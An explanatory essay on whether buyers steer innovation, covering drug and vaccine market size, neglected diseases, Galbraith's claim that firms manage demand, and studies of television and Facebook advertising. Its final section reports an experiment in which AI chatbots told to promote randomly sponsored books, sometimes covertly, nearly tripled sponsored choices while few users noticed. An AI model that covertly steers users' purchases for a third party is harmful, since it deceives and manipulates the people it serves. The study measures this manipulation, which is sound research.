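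Before the policies, companies started about one clinical trial every two years for each affected disease. Afterwards they started about 1.2 more a year than expected from the comparison diseases. Once a policy had been in place for seven years, about the time a vaccine takes to get from its first trial to approval, there were also 0.3 to 0.4 more approvals a year for each disease. Companies spent about 6 cents more a year on research for every extra dollar of yearly revenue they expected. This increase may be small partly because few candidate vaccines are ready for trials at short notice.

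Finkelstein found no increase in animal testing or patents, the earlier stages of research. Medicare Part D, a later American policy that subsidises prescription drugs for older people, greatly enlarged the market for some medicines, with similar results. Dubois and colleagues cite a study in which early clinical trials rose by 2.8 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in market size. But Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, found no causal effect on biomedical research in the decade after the programme began.

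Buyers seem to influence which drug candidates companies test in trials more than which ones scientists discover. More spending may produce a new drug fairly quickly for a disease scientists already understand, but it would probably do much less, at least for some years, for a disease few have studied.

### Patients weighted by what they can spend

Market size is the number of patients multiplied by what each patient, or an insurer or government on their behalf, will pay. Mises's concession that richer people cast more ballots in the market therefore applies to new medicines too.

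Suppose one disease affects a million people in a rich country and another, just as severe, affects a million people in a poor one. Each patient can spend $1,000 a year on treatment in the rich country and $100 in the poor one, so the markets are worth $1 billion and $100 million a year. If the elasticity of drug development with respect to market size is 1, and companies have developed ten drugs for the rich country's disease, they will have developed one for the poor country's.

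Now 10,000 more people fall ill in each country. Both markets grow by 1 per cent, and so does the number of drugs for each disease, which adds a tenth of a drug for the rich country's disease and a hundredth of a drug for the poor country's. If a disease has n patients and N drugs, and the elasticity is η, one more patient adds about η × N/n drugs. Each patient in the poor country thus has a tenth of the influence of a patient in the rich country, although the elasticity is 1 in both. The elasticity doesn't show this inequality because it uses percentage changes, which are relative to each market's own starting size.

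A higher elasticity makes the inequality worse. If it were 0.23 over the whole range, ten times the spending would lead to only 1.7 times as many drugs. At 1 it leads to ten times as many. (Both are rough, because economists estimate these elasticities from much smaller differences.)

Development costs can leave companies with no reason to develop drugs for the poorer patients. Dubois and colleagues estimate that a new drug has to earn $1.6 billion to $2 billion over its life to cover its costs, which at their discount rate is about $130 million to $165 million a year for twenty years. The rich country's $1 billion a year is enough for six or seven drugs, while the poor country's $100 million would not cover one, even if that drug captured the whole market. Studies of market size easily miss such cases. Acemoglu and Linn left out drugs for rare conditions, and Dubois and colleagues have no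 revenue figures for a class of drugs in periods when companies launched nothing in it.

Acemoglu and Linn also tested whether need affects drug development apart from market size. As a measure of need, they added to their equations the years of life Americans lost before age 65 to the diseases in each category. The effect of market size barely changed, and the years of life lost had no significant effect. This measure is crude, since it ignores deaths after 65 and illnesses that don't kill, but it gives no sign that companies favoured diseases because they were deadlier.

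### Diseases of the poor

The best-known global evidence is a 2002 count by Trouiller and colleagues, which found that only 16 of the 1,393 new drugs approved between 1975 and 1999, or about 1 per cent, were for tropical diseases and tuberculosis. *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases* repeated the count by the same method and found 32 such drugs. It also showed that the original 16 wrongly included five drugs that had not been approved in those years. With a wider definition of neglected diseases, which includes childhood HIV and some kinds of pneumonia and meningitis, the recount reached 46.

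*The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000-11)* (2013) lists 850 new products, of which 37 were for neglected diseases. Most of the 37 were new uses or formulations of existing drugs. Four of the 336 new chemical entities were for neglected diseases, three for malaria and one for diarrhoeal disease. Over the same period, according to *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development*, neglected diseases caused 10.5 per cent of the world's disease burden, measured in years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. Their share of new chemical entities was about 1.2 per cent.

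How much progress there has been since 1999 depends on which older count is used. Compared with the original count of 16, 37 products in twelve years looks like a great improvement. If the older count is 46 in twenty-five years, the rate rose from slightly under two a year to about three, and even that comparison mixes different lists of diseases and different definitions of "new".

A small number of drugs doesn't prove that money is the reason, since parasites may be harder to treat than high blood pressure. Research spending is more direct evidence. *Innovation in neglected tropical disease drug discovery and development* reports that spending in 1999 for each year of healthy life lost was about $307 for non-infectious lung diseases and $3 for neglected tropical diseases. Scientific difficulty also doesn't easily explain the history of eflornithine, a treatment for sleeping sickness. The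 drug already worked, but patients would not have the oral form today without the campaigns of the 1990s.

The same weighting affects ordinary shopping. Jaravel (2018), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, used barcode records from American shops between 2004 and 2015, when richer households' share of income was growing. Companies brought out more new products in the categories those households bought, and the extra competition lowered the prices of existing products. Prices rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth of households than for the richest fifth, and 0.88 points faster once Jaravel accounted for the wider choice of products. Organic spinach cost 60 per cent more than ordinary spinach in 2004 and only 7 per cent more in 2015.

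To check whether demand was the cause, Jaravel used a method like Acemoglu and Linn's and predicted growth in demand for each category from changes in the size of age, education, racial and regional groups. When demand for a category grew one percentage point faster, inflation for its existing products was about 0.4 points lower. He estimates that this mechanism explains more than half of the difference in inflation between rich and poor. His results are good evidence that consumers influence what companies develop, and that richer consumers have more influence.

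### Paying on behalf of patients

Governments and charities can change these weights. They can offer a prize for a successful drug, promise to buy a set number of doses at a fixed price if somebody develops them, or pay for the research themselves. The economist Michael Kremer has argued for such incentives for malaria and other diseases of poor countries. In the example, a promise to buy would have to add $900 million a year to make the two markets equal, but an extra $65 million a year would bring the poor country's market to $165 million, enough for a first drug.

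Public money changed what companies developed when Medicare decided to pay for flu vaccination. Finkelstein estimates that companies could expect the decision to add $98 million a year to the market. They started three clinical trials of flu vaccines in the ten years to 1992 and 16 in the seven years from 1993. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, since trials were also becoming more common for diseases that the decision did not affect.

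All the affected diseases already had vaccines, and she concluded that for most of them the new research was wasteful, because companies were mainly taking customers from each other. In one case, though, the benefits of the new research were larger than those of the extra vaccinations the policy was meant to achieve. A government that pays for a product has to decide what would count as an improvement, whereas in a market buyers decide this themselves.

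These schemes increase the money available to meet poor patients' needs, and the elasticity determines how much new research that money brings. Many needs can therefore go unmet even when the market-size elasticity is high. Companies that respond strongly to spending will neglect people who can't pay, but they will also do much more research for those people when somebody else offers to pay.

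## The Ford Mustang and the Edsel: Galbraith's claim that producers shape demand

The Ford Motor Company spent three and a half years preparing the Mustang before putting it on sale in the spring of 1964. It settled the design late in 1962 and was committed to it for about eighteen months before the launch. Ford spent $9 million on engineering and styling and $50 million on tools that could make nothing else before anyone had bought a Mustang. Galbraith (1967), in *The New Industrial State*, used these figures to argue that a company in Ford's position can't wait to find out what people want.

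A drug company with the same problem estimates how many patients there will be and how much they or their insurers can pay. Galbraith thought large manufacturers went further and made sure people wanted what they had already decided to make. If he was right, the measurements for eggs and medicines leave out something important, because they treat wants as coming from outside the industry.

### Why Ford could not wait for its customers

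Galbraith compared the Mustang with Ford's first car. Henry Ford and his partners founded the company in June 1903, with $28,000 in cash, and had a car on the market by October. They could buy ordinary steel from a warehouse in the morning and shape it that afternoon. The machine shop that made the engine and chassis could have switched to steam engines within hours. When customers complained that the cooling system and brakes did not work, Ford promptly fixed both. A company like this can follow its customers because it commits very little before it hears from them.

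Galbraith's explanation of what changed begins with technology. Engineers can't apply metallurgy or chemistry to a whole car, only to an engine block or a coat of paint, so they have to divide the work into small pieces. Each piece needs its own specialists and machines, and somebody has to coordinate them all. This takes time and money, and the firm can't easily get the money back if its plans change. It therefore has to decide what to make years before it can sell it. Galbraith thought it fairly safe to assume that people will still want strawberries, milk and fresh eggs in two or three years, but not that they will want a car of a particular colour or shape.

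The firm also needs to know what price it will get, which according to Galbraith is why large firms control their prices. But a fixed price makes sales less stable. When egg farms lose customers, the price of eggs falls, and the lower price brings back some of the sales. A car company that holds its price steady doesn't recover sales this way, so it has a strong reason to influence how many cars people want at that price.

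Affluence gives producers the opportunity to shape demand. A hungry man will spend his last dollar on food whatever the advertisements say, but a good salesman can steer a well-fed one towards an electric razor or toothbrush. Galbraith called this the management of demand. It includes advertising, especially on television, as well as packaging, model changes and any product feature the sales department can promote.

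The weakest part of this argument is its use of technology to explain persuasion. If companies advertised mainly to protect large, slow investments, the makers of the most complicated goods should advertise most. But soap makers generally spend a larger share of their revenue on advertising than car makers do, even though a new soap takes much less time and money to develop than a new car. Galbraith's chapter on managing demand opens with a passage from *Fortune* about Bristol-Myers, which ordinarily did consumer testing and market research before turning to its laboratories. A company that works in this order learns what people respond to before it designs anything. Persuasion may be as common as Galbraith thought, but long lead times explain only part of it.

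### The accepted and revised sequences

Galbraith named two accounts of how wants and output are connected. In the accepted sequence, a want begins with the individual or comes to him from his surroundings. He buys things to satisfy it, his purchases change how profitable different products are, and firms respond. Instructions travel in one direction, from consumer to market to producer. In the revised sequence, the firm "reaches forward to control its markets and on beyond to manage the market behavior" of its customers, and shapes their social attitudes, most importantly the belief that goods matter. Galbraith thought that without constant advertising, people who already had plenty might want fewer new things and work less to get them.

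Galbraith applied the revised sequence only to what he called the planning system, meaning the large corporations. At the end of 1974 the 200 largest American manufacturers owned two thirds of all assets used in manufacturing. He thought the accepted sequence still held for farms, small shops and most personal services. He complained that economists illustrate their theory of the consumer with bread, tea, oranges, salt and sugar, for which demand is unusually hard to manage. Demand for eggs is also hard to manage, so their high production response is not evidence against him.

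Galbraith accepted that even inside the planning system, consumers could reject persuasion and force firms to adapt. The two sequences existed side by side "in the manner of a reversible chemical reaction". This makes his position more believable but harder to test, since nearly any sales figures fit some mixture of the two, and the book does not estimate how much of each there is.

Galbraith's son James, also an economist, restated the argument in The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic*. In his version, large firms look at what is technically possible, do some market research, decide what they like, and then use advertising and consumer credit to make sure it sells. He adds that Boeing would not have built its 787 airliner if it had doubted that it could sell it. This concedes more than he seems to intend, because if such doubts can stop an aircraft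 from being built, then production depends on what the firm expects customers to want, which is a large part of the accepted sequence.

### Wants that production creates

The revised sequence grew out of an argument Galbraith made in *The Affluent Society* (1958) about what he called the dependence effect. As a society gets richer, he argued, the process that satisfies wants increasingly creates them. This can happen passively, when people see what their neighbours have and want it too, or actively, through advertising. Kansas State University's *John Kenneth Galbraith* quotes his conclusion that "one cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants". He was attacking the American preoccupation with total output, which in his view let private consumption grow at the expense of public services. He also thought lending was part of the process. *The Economic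 Contributions of John Kenneth Galbraith* (2006) quotes his remark that a society willing to spend so much on persuading people of their wants would naturally go on to finance them.

The idea that economic activity forms wants predates Galbraith. Dunn (2010), in *The management of specific demand*, quotes the American economist Frank Knight, who in 1924 compared wants to a channel and economic activity to the river running through it. The channel directs the river in the short run, but the river cuts the channel in the long run. Galbraith added the claim that large corporations take the initiative in shaping wants. In a 1972 letter to The New York Review of Books, he distinguished his view on this ground from that of Thorstein Veblen, who is famous for explaining consumption by the pursuit of status. Veblen, he wrote, "made no point of advertising".

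The best-known reply came from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The "Non Sequitur" of the "Dependence Effect"*, Hayek (1961) accepted that people learn most of their wants, including the wish for music and literature, and thought the innate ones were probably limited to food, shelter and sex. If a desire were unimportant because it is not innate, he argued, "the whole cultural achievement of man" would be unimportant too. Novels, for example, aren't worthless just because novelists create the demand for them by writing them.

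This shows that a want isn't unimportant just because it was created. But part of Galbraith's argument still holds. Suppose Ford's advertising makes a man want a Mustang, and he buys one. Getting the car doesn't prove that he is better off than before he saw the advertisement, since he wasn't missing a Mustang then. He may well be better off, as readers of novels are, but the evidence has to be some benefit other than the satisfied want.

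Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. He argued that each producer tries to make its product attractive, but its efforts are one influence among many, and consumers can still choose between rival offers. He was surely right about single firms, but competing firms can push tastes in the same direction. Every car company promotes driving along with its own cars, while hardly anybody advertises walking. Producers together could shape tastes without any one of them controlling the result, just as Hutt's buyers together direct production.

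### Whether advertising cancels out

In 1967 Robert Solow, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote a hostile review of *The New Industrial State* in *The Public Interest*, and Galbraith replied in the same issue. According to *The sovereign and the sovereign consumer* (2012), Solow doubted that Galbraith had a scientific method at all, as opposed to "magisterial observation". Murray Rothbard had made a similar but blunter complaint about Galbraith's earlier book. In the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, he calls the theory of created wants a flimsy assertion with hardly any evidence.

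Solow did not deny that advertising sells things, but he questioned its effect on total demand. He supposed that if the car-rental companies Hertz and Avis both halved their advertising, they would divide the market in much the same proportions as before, so much of their advertising merely cancels out. For Galbraith to be right, people would also have to rent fewer cars altogether and, if every industry cut its advertising, spend less of their income. Solow saw no good evidence that they would.

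Galbraith called the idea that competing advertising ends in a functionless deadlock "nonsense". He argued that if advertising can move buyers from one detergent to another, it must also be able to move them from one kind of product to another. Even a sole American car maker with no competition from imports would have to manage demand, he said, because people could choose other transport or spend their money on other things.

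His first step is too quick. Two detergents are nearly the same, so a shopper loses almost nothing by switching, and a jingle may be enough to persuade her. Persuading her to buy a car instead of a bigger flat is much harder. Advertising may well affect both choices, but a large effect on the first is no evidence of a large effect on the second. The economist Joshua Gans, writing on Digitopoly in 2017, thinks Solow's side should have some doubts too, because so many businesses keep paying for advertisements that Google and Facebook earn nearly all their revenue from them. But Solow would also expect this, since Hertz has to advertise as long as Avis does, even if the two campaigns leave the total number of rented cars unchanged. Measurements of how advertising changes a brand's own sales therefore can't settle the disagreement about total sales, although they do put an upper bound on how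 powerful persuasion can be.

### What the Edsel proves

The standard counterexample is another Ford car, the Edsel. Ford launched it in 1957, seven years before the Mustang, after long preparation and with heavy advertising. Ford sold far fewer than it had planned and dropped the car in 1959. In early editions of *The New Industrial State*, Galbraith predicted that "the more impulsive critic" would bring up the Edsel, and in a later edition he reported that critics had. He admitted that producers do not manage demand perfectly, but argued that the Edsel is famous because it was so exceptional.

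One failed car can't refute a claim about what usually happens, but the Edsel's fame is poor evidence that such failures are rare. People remember the Edsel because Ford lost so much money on it, whereas hardly anyone remembers the small products that failed in the same year. To show that such failures are exceptional, Galbraith would have to know how many new products sell roughly as planned, and his answer to the critics doesn't include that figure. Without it, his theory is hard to test, because he can count any success as confirmation that the firm managed demand and any failure as an exception he already allowed for.

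The Mustang wasn't a complete success for planning either. Galbraith mentions in passing that Ford's plans for its output and sales were too modest. Using similar methods, Ford overestimated demand for the Edsel and underestimated demand for the Mustang, so something it did not control made the difference. Buyers' own wants are the obvious explanation, but the recession that was beginning when the Edsel came out is another possible one.

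The later decline of large American firms raises the same problem on a larger scale. Gans lists the ten most valuable American companies of 1967 and of 2017, and only Standard Oil, by then part of ExxonMobil, appears on both lists. James Galbraith replies that the decline of particular firms doesn't prove that they never had power. In his view, the Japanese car makers of the 1970s were a rival planning system that had become strong enough to challenge the American one, not a return of the free market. That may be true, but American drivers still decided which of the two sold more cars. He also points out that the Reagan administration responded with "voluntary" limits on Japanese exports. American car makers would have had little need for such limits if they could have managed their customers well enough.

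### Tastes from institutions, and tastes that stay the same

In 1972 the American economist Herbert Gintis argued that tastes depend on the economic system, but that advertising is not the main reason. People develop their wants at work, at school and in their communities. Someone with a dull job and no say in it, in a town with few places to meet, may sensibly put his energy into buying things, because goods are the satisfaction he can most easily get. Banning advertisements would not change this much. On Gintis's account, firms can shape tastes without planning to. A car company that builds a dull assembly line to cut costs may also influence what its workers want outside work.

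George Stigler and Gary Becker took the opposite position in 1977, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed to treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. To do this, they redefined what people have tastes for. On their account, a household ultimately wants things like musical enjoyment, health or distinction, which it produces from time, skill and purchased goods such as records and cars. A person who listens to more and more music has become better at enjoying it through practice, so each hour gives her more, although her taste for music is unchanged. Similarly, an advertisement can persuade a buyer that a Mustang supplies a lot of distinction for its price, without making him care more about distinction.

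This approach is useful because "their tastes changed" can explain anything. Stigler and Becker offered it as a method to judge by its results, not as something they could prove directly. But it doesn't answer Galbraith's question of who started the process that led to the purchase. Ford may have changed the man's tastes or only his beliefs about what a Mustang would do for him, but either way he buys the car because of something Ford did. The difference matters a great deal for whether he is better off.

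### Influence in both directions

A small model shows what happens when both sequences operate at once. Let Q be the output of some product and T the public's taste for it, meaning how many units people would buy at a given price. Measure both as differences from their usual level, and write

Q = a·T + u

T = b·Q + v.

Here a is how strongly output follows taste, and b is how strongly taste follows output, through the advertising, displays and habits that come with it. The producers' own plans are u, and v is consumers' independent wants, which covers everything that changes taste without coming from this industry. A pure accepted sequence has b = 0, and a pure revised sequence has a = 0. Putting each equation into the other gives

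Q = (a·v + u) / (1 − a·b)

T = (v + b·u) / (1 − a·b).

Suppose a is 0.8, which was the production response in the egg example. If producers have no influence on taste and consumers independently come to want 100 more units, output rises by 80. Now let b be 0.5. Output again rises by 80 at first, but this raises taste by another 40, which raises output by 32, which raises taste by 16, and so on. The total rise in output is 133. (The product a·b has to be below 1, or the rounds would never die out.)

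A researcher who measured consumers' influence by how much output changes in response to an independent change in wants would therefore get 0.8 when producers have no effect on taste and 1.33 when they have a considerable one. This measure is higher in the second economy because producers shape taste there. If u and v are uncorrelated and have equal variance, producers' plans explain b²/(1 + b²), or 20 per cent, of the variance of taste in the second economy. Consumers' independent wants explain a²/(1 + a²), or 39 per cent, of the variance of output in both economies. A large response to a change in wants is thus compatible with the revised sequence.

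### Why sales figures cannot settle the argument

With perfect records of output and error-free surveys of people's tastes, we could calculate how much output varies, how much taste varies and how closely the two move together. Those three numbers can't determine the model's four unknowns, which are a, b and the variances of u and v, so several very different economies would produce the same three numbers. With suitable variances of u and v, the three economies below have identical variation in output and taste and the same correlation of 0.91 between them.

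| Economy | a | b | Rise in output when independent wants rise by 1 | Rise in taste when producers' plans rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted sequence only | 1.04 | 0 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Revised sequence only | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.83 |

Longer records would not help, for the reason Elmer Working gave about demand curves. Real sales figures are less informative than these imaginary records because they contain no separate measure of taste. When people bought far more Mustangs than Ford had planned for, Galbraith could say Ford had prepared buyers well, and Hayek could say they had found a car they liked.

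### Which intervention would tell them apart

The two sequences predict different results when only one side changes. To test the accepted sequence, a researcher needs a change in wants that producers did not cause, such as a health scare. The change in output divided by the change in taste gives a, which is zero if output doesn't respond. In the economy where both sequences operate, a is 1.33/1.67, or 0.8.

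A test of the revised sequence has to change producers' plans while consumers' independent wants stay the same. A company could advertise a new car heavily in randomly chosen cities and not in others, charging the same price everywhere so that discounts don't affect the result. If people in both groups of cities want the car equally, the advertising has no effect on taste. This experiment would test only one way producers might shape taste. It would miss habits that take ten years to form, and nobody can randomly assign cities to the kinds of work and community life that Gintis had in mind.

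One more test is needed for Galbraith's strongest claim, which the model so far leaves out. He thought that when sales slip, a large firm looks for a new selling formula and can nearly always find one. Its persuasion then moves against consumers' independent wants. If the firm offsets a fraction k of every change in those wants, the effect of v on output falls to

a·(1 − k) / (1 − a·b).

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the effect falls from 1.33 to 0.67 if the firm offsets half of each change in consumers' wants. If it offsets all of each change, consumers have no influence, even though their wants keep changing and the firm keeps tracking them closely. A sign of such offsetting would be a fall in demand that producers did not cause, followed by a recovery that they did.

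American cigarettes in the 1950s fit this description quite well. Sales fell when research linked smoking to lung cancer, then recovered while companies promoted filter brands, which many smokers believed to be much safer than they were.

A recovery in sales doesn't by itself show that a firm managed demand. Galbraith counted redesigning a product as managing demand, along with advertising and packaging. But a company that wins customers back by fixing what they disliked has followed their wishes, as Ford did when it repaired the brakes in 1903.

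## Television advertising for 288 brands: how far sellers move purchases

Galbraith's revised sequence depends on large firms being able to persuade people to buy more. Television advertising is a good test of this because people's exposure to a brand's ads varies by city and week, partly for reasons unrelated to how much they want the product. For most established brands in American shops, extra television advertising hardly changes sales.

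### How much a firm should advertise

Advertising elasticity is the percentage change in sales when advertising rises by one per cent. If a juice company advertises 10 per cent more and its sales rise from 1,000,000 bottles a month to 1,002,000, its advertising elasticity is 0.02. Some people who see an advertisement buy the juice weeks later, so a long-term elasticity also includes those later sales.

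In 1954 the economists Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner worked out how much a firm should spend on advertising to earn the most profit. Let A be its advertising budget, PQ its sales revenue and Ea its advertising elasticity. Raising the budget by one per cent costs 0.01 × A. It brings in 0.01 × Ea × PQ of extra revenue, of which the firm keeps its margin, (P − MC)/P. At the most profitable budget the cost and the gain are equal, so

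A / PQ = Ea × (P − MC)/P.

By Lerner's formula, the most profitable margin is 1/|ε|, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. This gives the Dorfman-Steiner rule:

A / PQ = Ea / |ε|.

Suppose the juice company has sales of $100 million a year, an advertising elasticity of 0.02 and a price elasticity of −2. It should spend 0.02/2, or 1 per cent of its revenue, on advertising, which is $1 million. Spending another $10,000 would raise sales by 0.02 per cent, or $20,000. Half of that is margin, so the firm would just break even on the extra advertising. If buyers were less sensitive to price, the margin on each bottle would be larger and more advertising would be profitable.

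### The 288 brands

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated advertising elasticities for 288 brands of packaged goods. They started with the 500 best-selling brands in the checkout records of American shops between 2010 and 2014, and kept those they could match to television advertising records. For each brand, they related weekly sales in up to 12,671 shops to prices and to how much advertising local viewers had seen. In their main estimates, an advertisement's effect fades by a tenth every week, so about half is left after seven weeks. They stopped counting the effect after a year.

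Companies tend to advertise where and when people already want the product. Ice cream sales and advertising would both rise in summer even if the advertisements had no effect. To remove such patterns, Shapiro and colleagues compared each shop with itself over time and allowed for the time of year and national changes from month to month. Much of the remaining variation in advertising comes from how television stations sell airtime. Advertisers buy as much as 80 per cent of it well in advance, and stations sell leftover slots cheaply in bundles, so a brand may get more airtime in one city than in another for reasons unrelated to its customers.

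As a check, they compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of the border between two television markets. Companies have to buy airtime for a whole market, so shoppers who live a few miles apart may see quite different amounts of advertising for the same brand. The median elasticity in this comparison was 0.0136, almost the same as the 0.0140 in the main estimates.

The mean elasticity was 0.023. The middle half of the estimates ran from −0.008 to 0.043, and a tenth were above 0.092. Two thirds were not statistically distinguishable from zero, 26 per cent were significantly positive, and 7 per cent were significantly negative. If advertising had no effect, chance alone would make about 2.5 per cent significantly negative, so either some campaigns put buyers off or the method left some confounding. Noisy data do not fully explain the many insignificant results, because the median among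 brands with more precise estimates was only 0.0085.

With an advertising elasticity of 0.014, a brand that doubles its television advertising sells about 1 per cent more. The same brands had a median price elasticity of about −1.6, so a price cut of 1 per cent would raise sales about as much as tripling the advertising.

### Whether the advertising pays

By the Dorfman-Steiner rule, a brand with these median elasticities should spend 0.014/1.6, or about 0.9 per cent, of its revenue on television advertising. The median brand spent 2.8 per cent. Even 0.9 per cent is high, because under the rule a price elasticity of 1.6 implies a margin of more than 60 per cent, whereas Shapiro and colleagues assume that manufacturers keep between 20 and 40 per cent of the shop price. At those margins the most profitable share is between 0.3 and 0.6 per cent.

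The study estimates what a brand would have gained by not advertising in a given week and leaving its other weeks unchanged. For more than 80 per cent of brands, the week's advertising cost more than it earned. At a margin of 30 per cent, the median return was −88 per cent, meaning that a dollar of advertising brought in 12 cents of profit. Compared with never advertising, the median return was −57 per cent, and about a third of brands came out ahead.

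The second figure also gives a rough idea of how much television advertising moves purchases in total. If a dollar of advertising earns 43 cents of profit and the margin is 30 per cent, it brings in about $1.40 of sales. A brand that spends 2.8 per cent of its revenue on advertising therefore owes about 4 per cent of its sales to it. (This combines medians that may belong to different brands, so it is only approximate.)

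Shapiro and colleagues suggest two reasons why firms keep paying for advertising that loses money. Managers may fear for their careers if they reveal that their campaigns don't work, or they may believe the conventional wisdom that advertising is effective. The researchers' conversations with managers supported both. If these explanations are right, the money that companies spend on advertising is weak evidence of its power over consumers, which undermines Joshua Gans's argument that Solow's side should have some doubts because companies spend so much.

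Older research found that companies judged their advertising budgets better. Grabowski, in *The Effects of Advertising on Intraindustry Shifts in Demand*, calculated the most profitable ratio of advertising to sales for several industries. For cigarettes, soft drinks and cereals, it was close to the ratio companies chose. Advertising may have worked better then, or Grabowski's estimates may have been too high for the reasons that affect much of the older literature.

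### Why older estimates were larger

Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch (2011) combined many published studies in a meta-analysis, *How Well Does Advertising Work?*, and found a mean long-term elasticity of 0.24, about ten times the mean for the 288 brands. An earlier meta-analysis had implied 0.41.

Confounding explains part of the difference. When Shapiro and colleagues left out their adjustments for shop, season and month, their median elasticity rose from 0.014 to 0.030. Omitting such adjustments can double an estimate, but that is too little to explain a tenfold difference.

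Publication bias probably explains much of the rest. Researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results, and a study with noisy data can only get one if its estimate is large. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.02 and a study measures it with a standard error of 0.10. The estimate then has to be at least about 0.20 to be significant. If only significant results are published, every published study this noisy will, without anyone fabricating data, report at least about ten times the true effect.

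Because of this bias, noisier studies report larger effects. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, found this pattern in 538 estimates from 40 studies and used it to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. The correction lowered the average from 0.09 to 0.0008 in the short term and from 0.14 to 0.03 in the long term. The corrected long-term average comes from only 42 estimates, is not distinguishable from zero, and fell to 0.0008 when they added more studies. They prefer a range of 0.003 to 0.10, depending on the circumstances, with the highest values for cases like internet advertising for new entertainment products.

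Experiments avoid both problems. In the 1980s, researchers randomly varied the television advertising that American households received, and Shapiro and colleagues report that the average elasticity for established products was 0.05. Their own average is about half that, which could mean that television advertising has become less effective. In all the stronger studies, the elasticity for an ordinary established brand is well below 0.1.

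### What is left of Galbraith's claim

In the model with influence in both directions, b is how many more units people want when producers make one more. It was 0.5 in the example of an economy where producers shape taste. If a firm that plans to make 1 per cent more also advertises 1 per cent more, then at an elasticity of 0.014 people want 0.014 per cent more, so television advertising contributes only about 0.014 to b.

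Galbraith's strongest claim, that a large firm can nearly always find a way to restore its sales, fits these estimates even less well. To reverse a 5 per cent fall in sales through television advertising alone, the median brand would need nearly forty times its usual amount, and a brand with the mean elasticity would need nine times its usual amount. No firm advertises on that scale, so these figures show only that the ordinary method of buying more advertising would fail. The tenth of brands with elasticities above 0.09 could do it with about 75 per cent more advertising, but estimates that far from the average are the least precise.

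This is strong evidence that television advertising does not let the maker of a familiar soap or soft drink decide how much it will sell. It is much weaker evidence about the Mustang. Shapiro and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new products, and Korkames and colleagues find higher elasticities for products whose sales are still growing. Buyers already know what Coca-Cola tastes like, but an advertisement for a new car may give them information they lack.

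The method also can't detect slow or widespread influence. Because it compares each shop with itself over time, it removes any lasting difference between places, and the adjustment for each month removes whatever changed across the whole country. If sixty years of advertising had taught Americans to drink something sweet with every meal, they would do so in every television market and every week of the data, and the elasticities would look the same as if advertising had taught them nothing. The method would also miss what people learned from advertisements as children, and influence through other routes, such as a product's design or the options that a shop presents first.

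Solow and Galbraith disagreed about whole categories of goods, and there is some evidence at that level. In a larger sample of 1,096 estimates, Korkames and colleagues found that advertising elasticities were 0.003 to 0.01 lower for categories than for single brands, depending on the model. Solow would expect this, because some of one brand's gains come from its rivals. But the difference is not significant in the model with the strictest controls, and these estimates would also miss slow changes.

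If Hertz's and Avis's advertising merely cancels out, a rival's advertising should reduce a brand's sales by about as much as the brand's own advertising raises them. Shapiro and colleagues estimated the effect of the main competitor's advertising and found results centred on zero, with as many significant gains as losses. A rival's advertising can take customers from a brand, but it can also bring new customers to the whole category. The estimates vary too widely across brands, though, to rule out either Solow's view or Galbraith's.

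### Facebook without advertisements

Since 2013, Facebook has shown no newsfeed advertisements to a random 0.5 per cent of its users, a much longer experiment than any television campaign could provide. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this experiment to test whether advertisements make Facebook less valuable to its users.

A 2022 survey offered each of 53,083 people in thirteen countries between $5 and $100 to deactivate Facebook for a month. Some of those who accepted later received the offer for real, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median user without advertisements wanted $31.95, and the median user with them wanted $31.04. The difference of 90 cents was not significant, and the survey would probably have detected a difference of more than $3.18. Users who saw advertisements spent 9.4 per cent less time on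 Facebook, yet they valued it about as much as users who did not.

Four of the seven researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, and had a financial interest in it. The random assignment and large sample still make the result fairly convincing, but it doesn't answer Galbraith's question, because it compares how much people value Facebook, not what they buy or how much they want to buy. Nine years of advertisements could have made people long for new kitchens without changing their price for giving up Facebook for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that extra purchases would be ambiguous, since advertisements may help people find things they want or persuade them to buy things they don't need.

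The experiment also removed advertisements only for individual people while companies kept advertising to everybody else, so the products on sale and their prices stayed the same. Without any advertising on Facebook, the products might have been different, and prices might have been higher if new companies found it harder to reach customers.

### When a chatbot makes the recommendation

Unlike a television advertisement, which usually interrupts people who are not shopping, a recommendation reaches them while they are choosing. More people now ask conversational AI systems for recommendations. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far such a system can steer a purchase.

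Researchers recruited 2,012 frequent readers of e-books and asked each to choose one book to receive from a real catalogue of Kindle titles. They had randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most participants. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, readers had no reason of their own to prefer them, so any shift towards them must come from the promotion.

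| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

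Participants who noticed no promotion count as zero in the last column. Moving from a search engine to a chatbot did not significantly change what people chose, but telling the chatbot to persuade them nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored book. If the persuasion drove nobody away from sponsored books, about half of the people who would otherwise have chosen another book switched. The five models did not differ significantly.

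Warnings and labels reduced the share of participants who took a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. More than half still took one after learning that the chatbot would promote some. A chatbot that hid its purpose persuaded fewer people than one with warnings and labels, but only 15 per cent of them reported noticing any bias.

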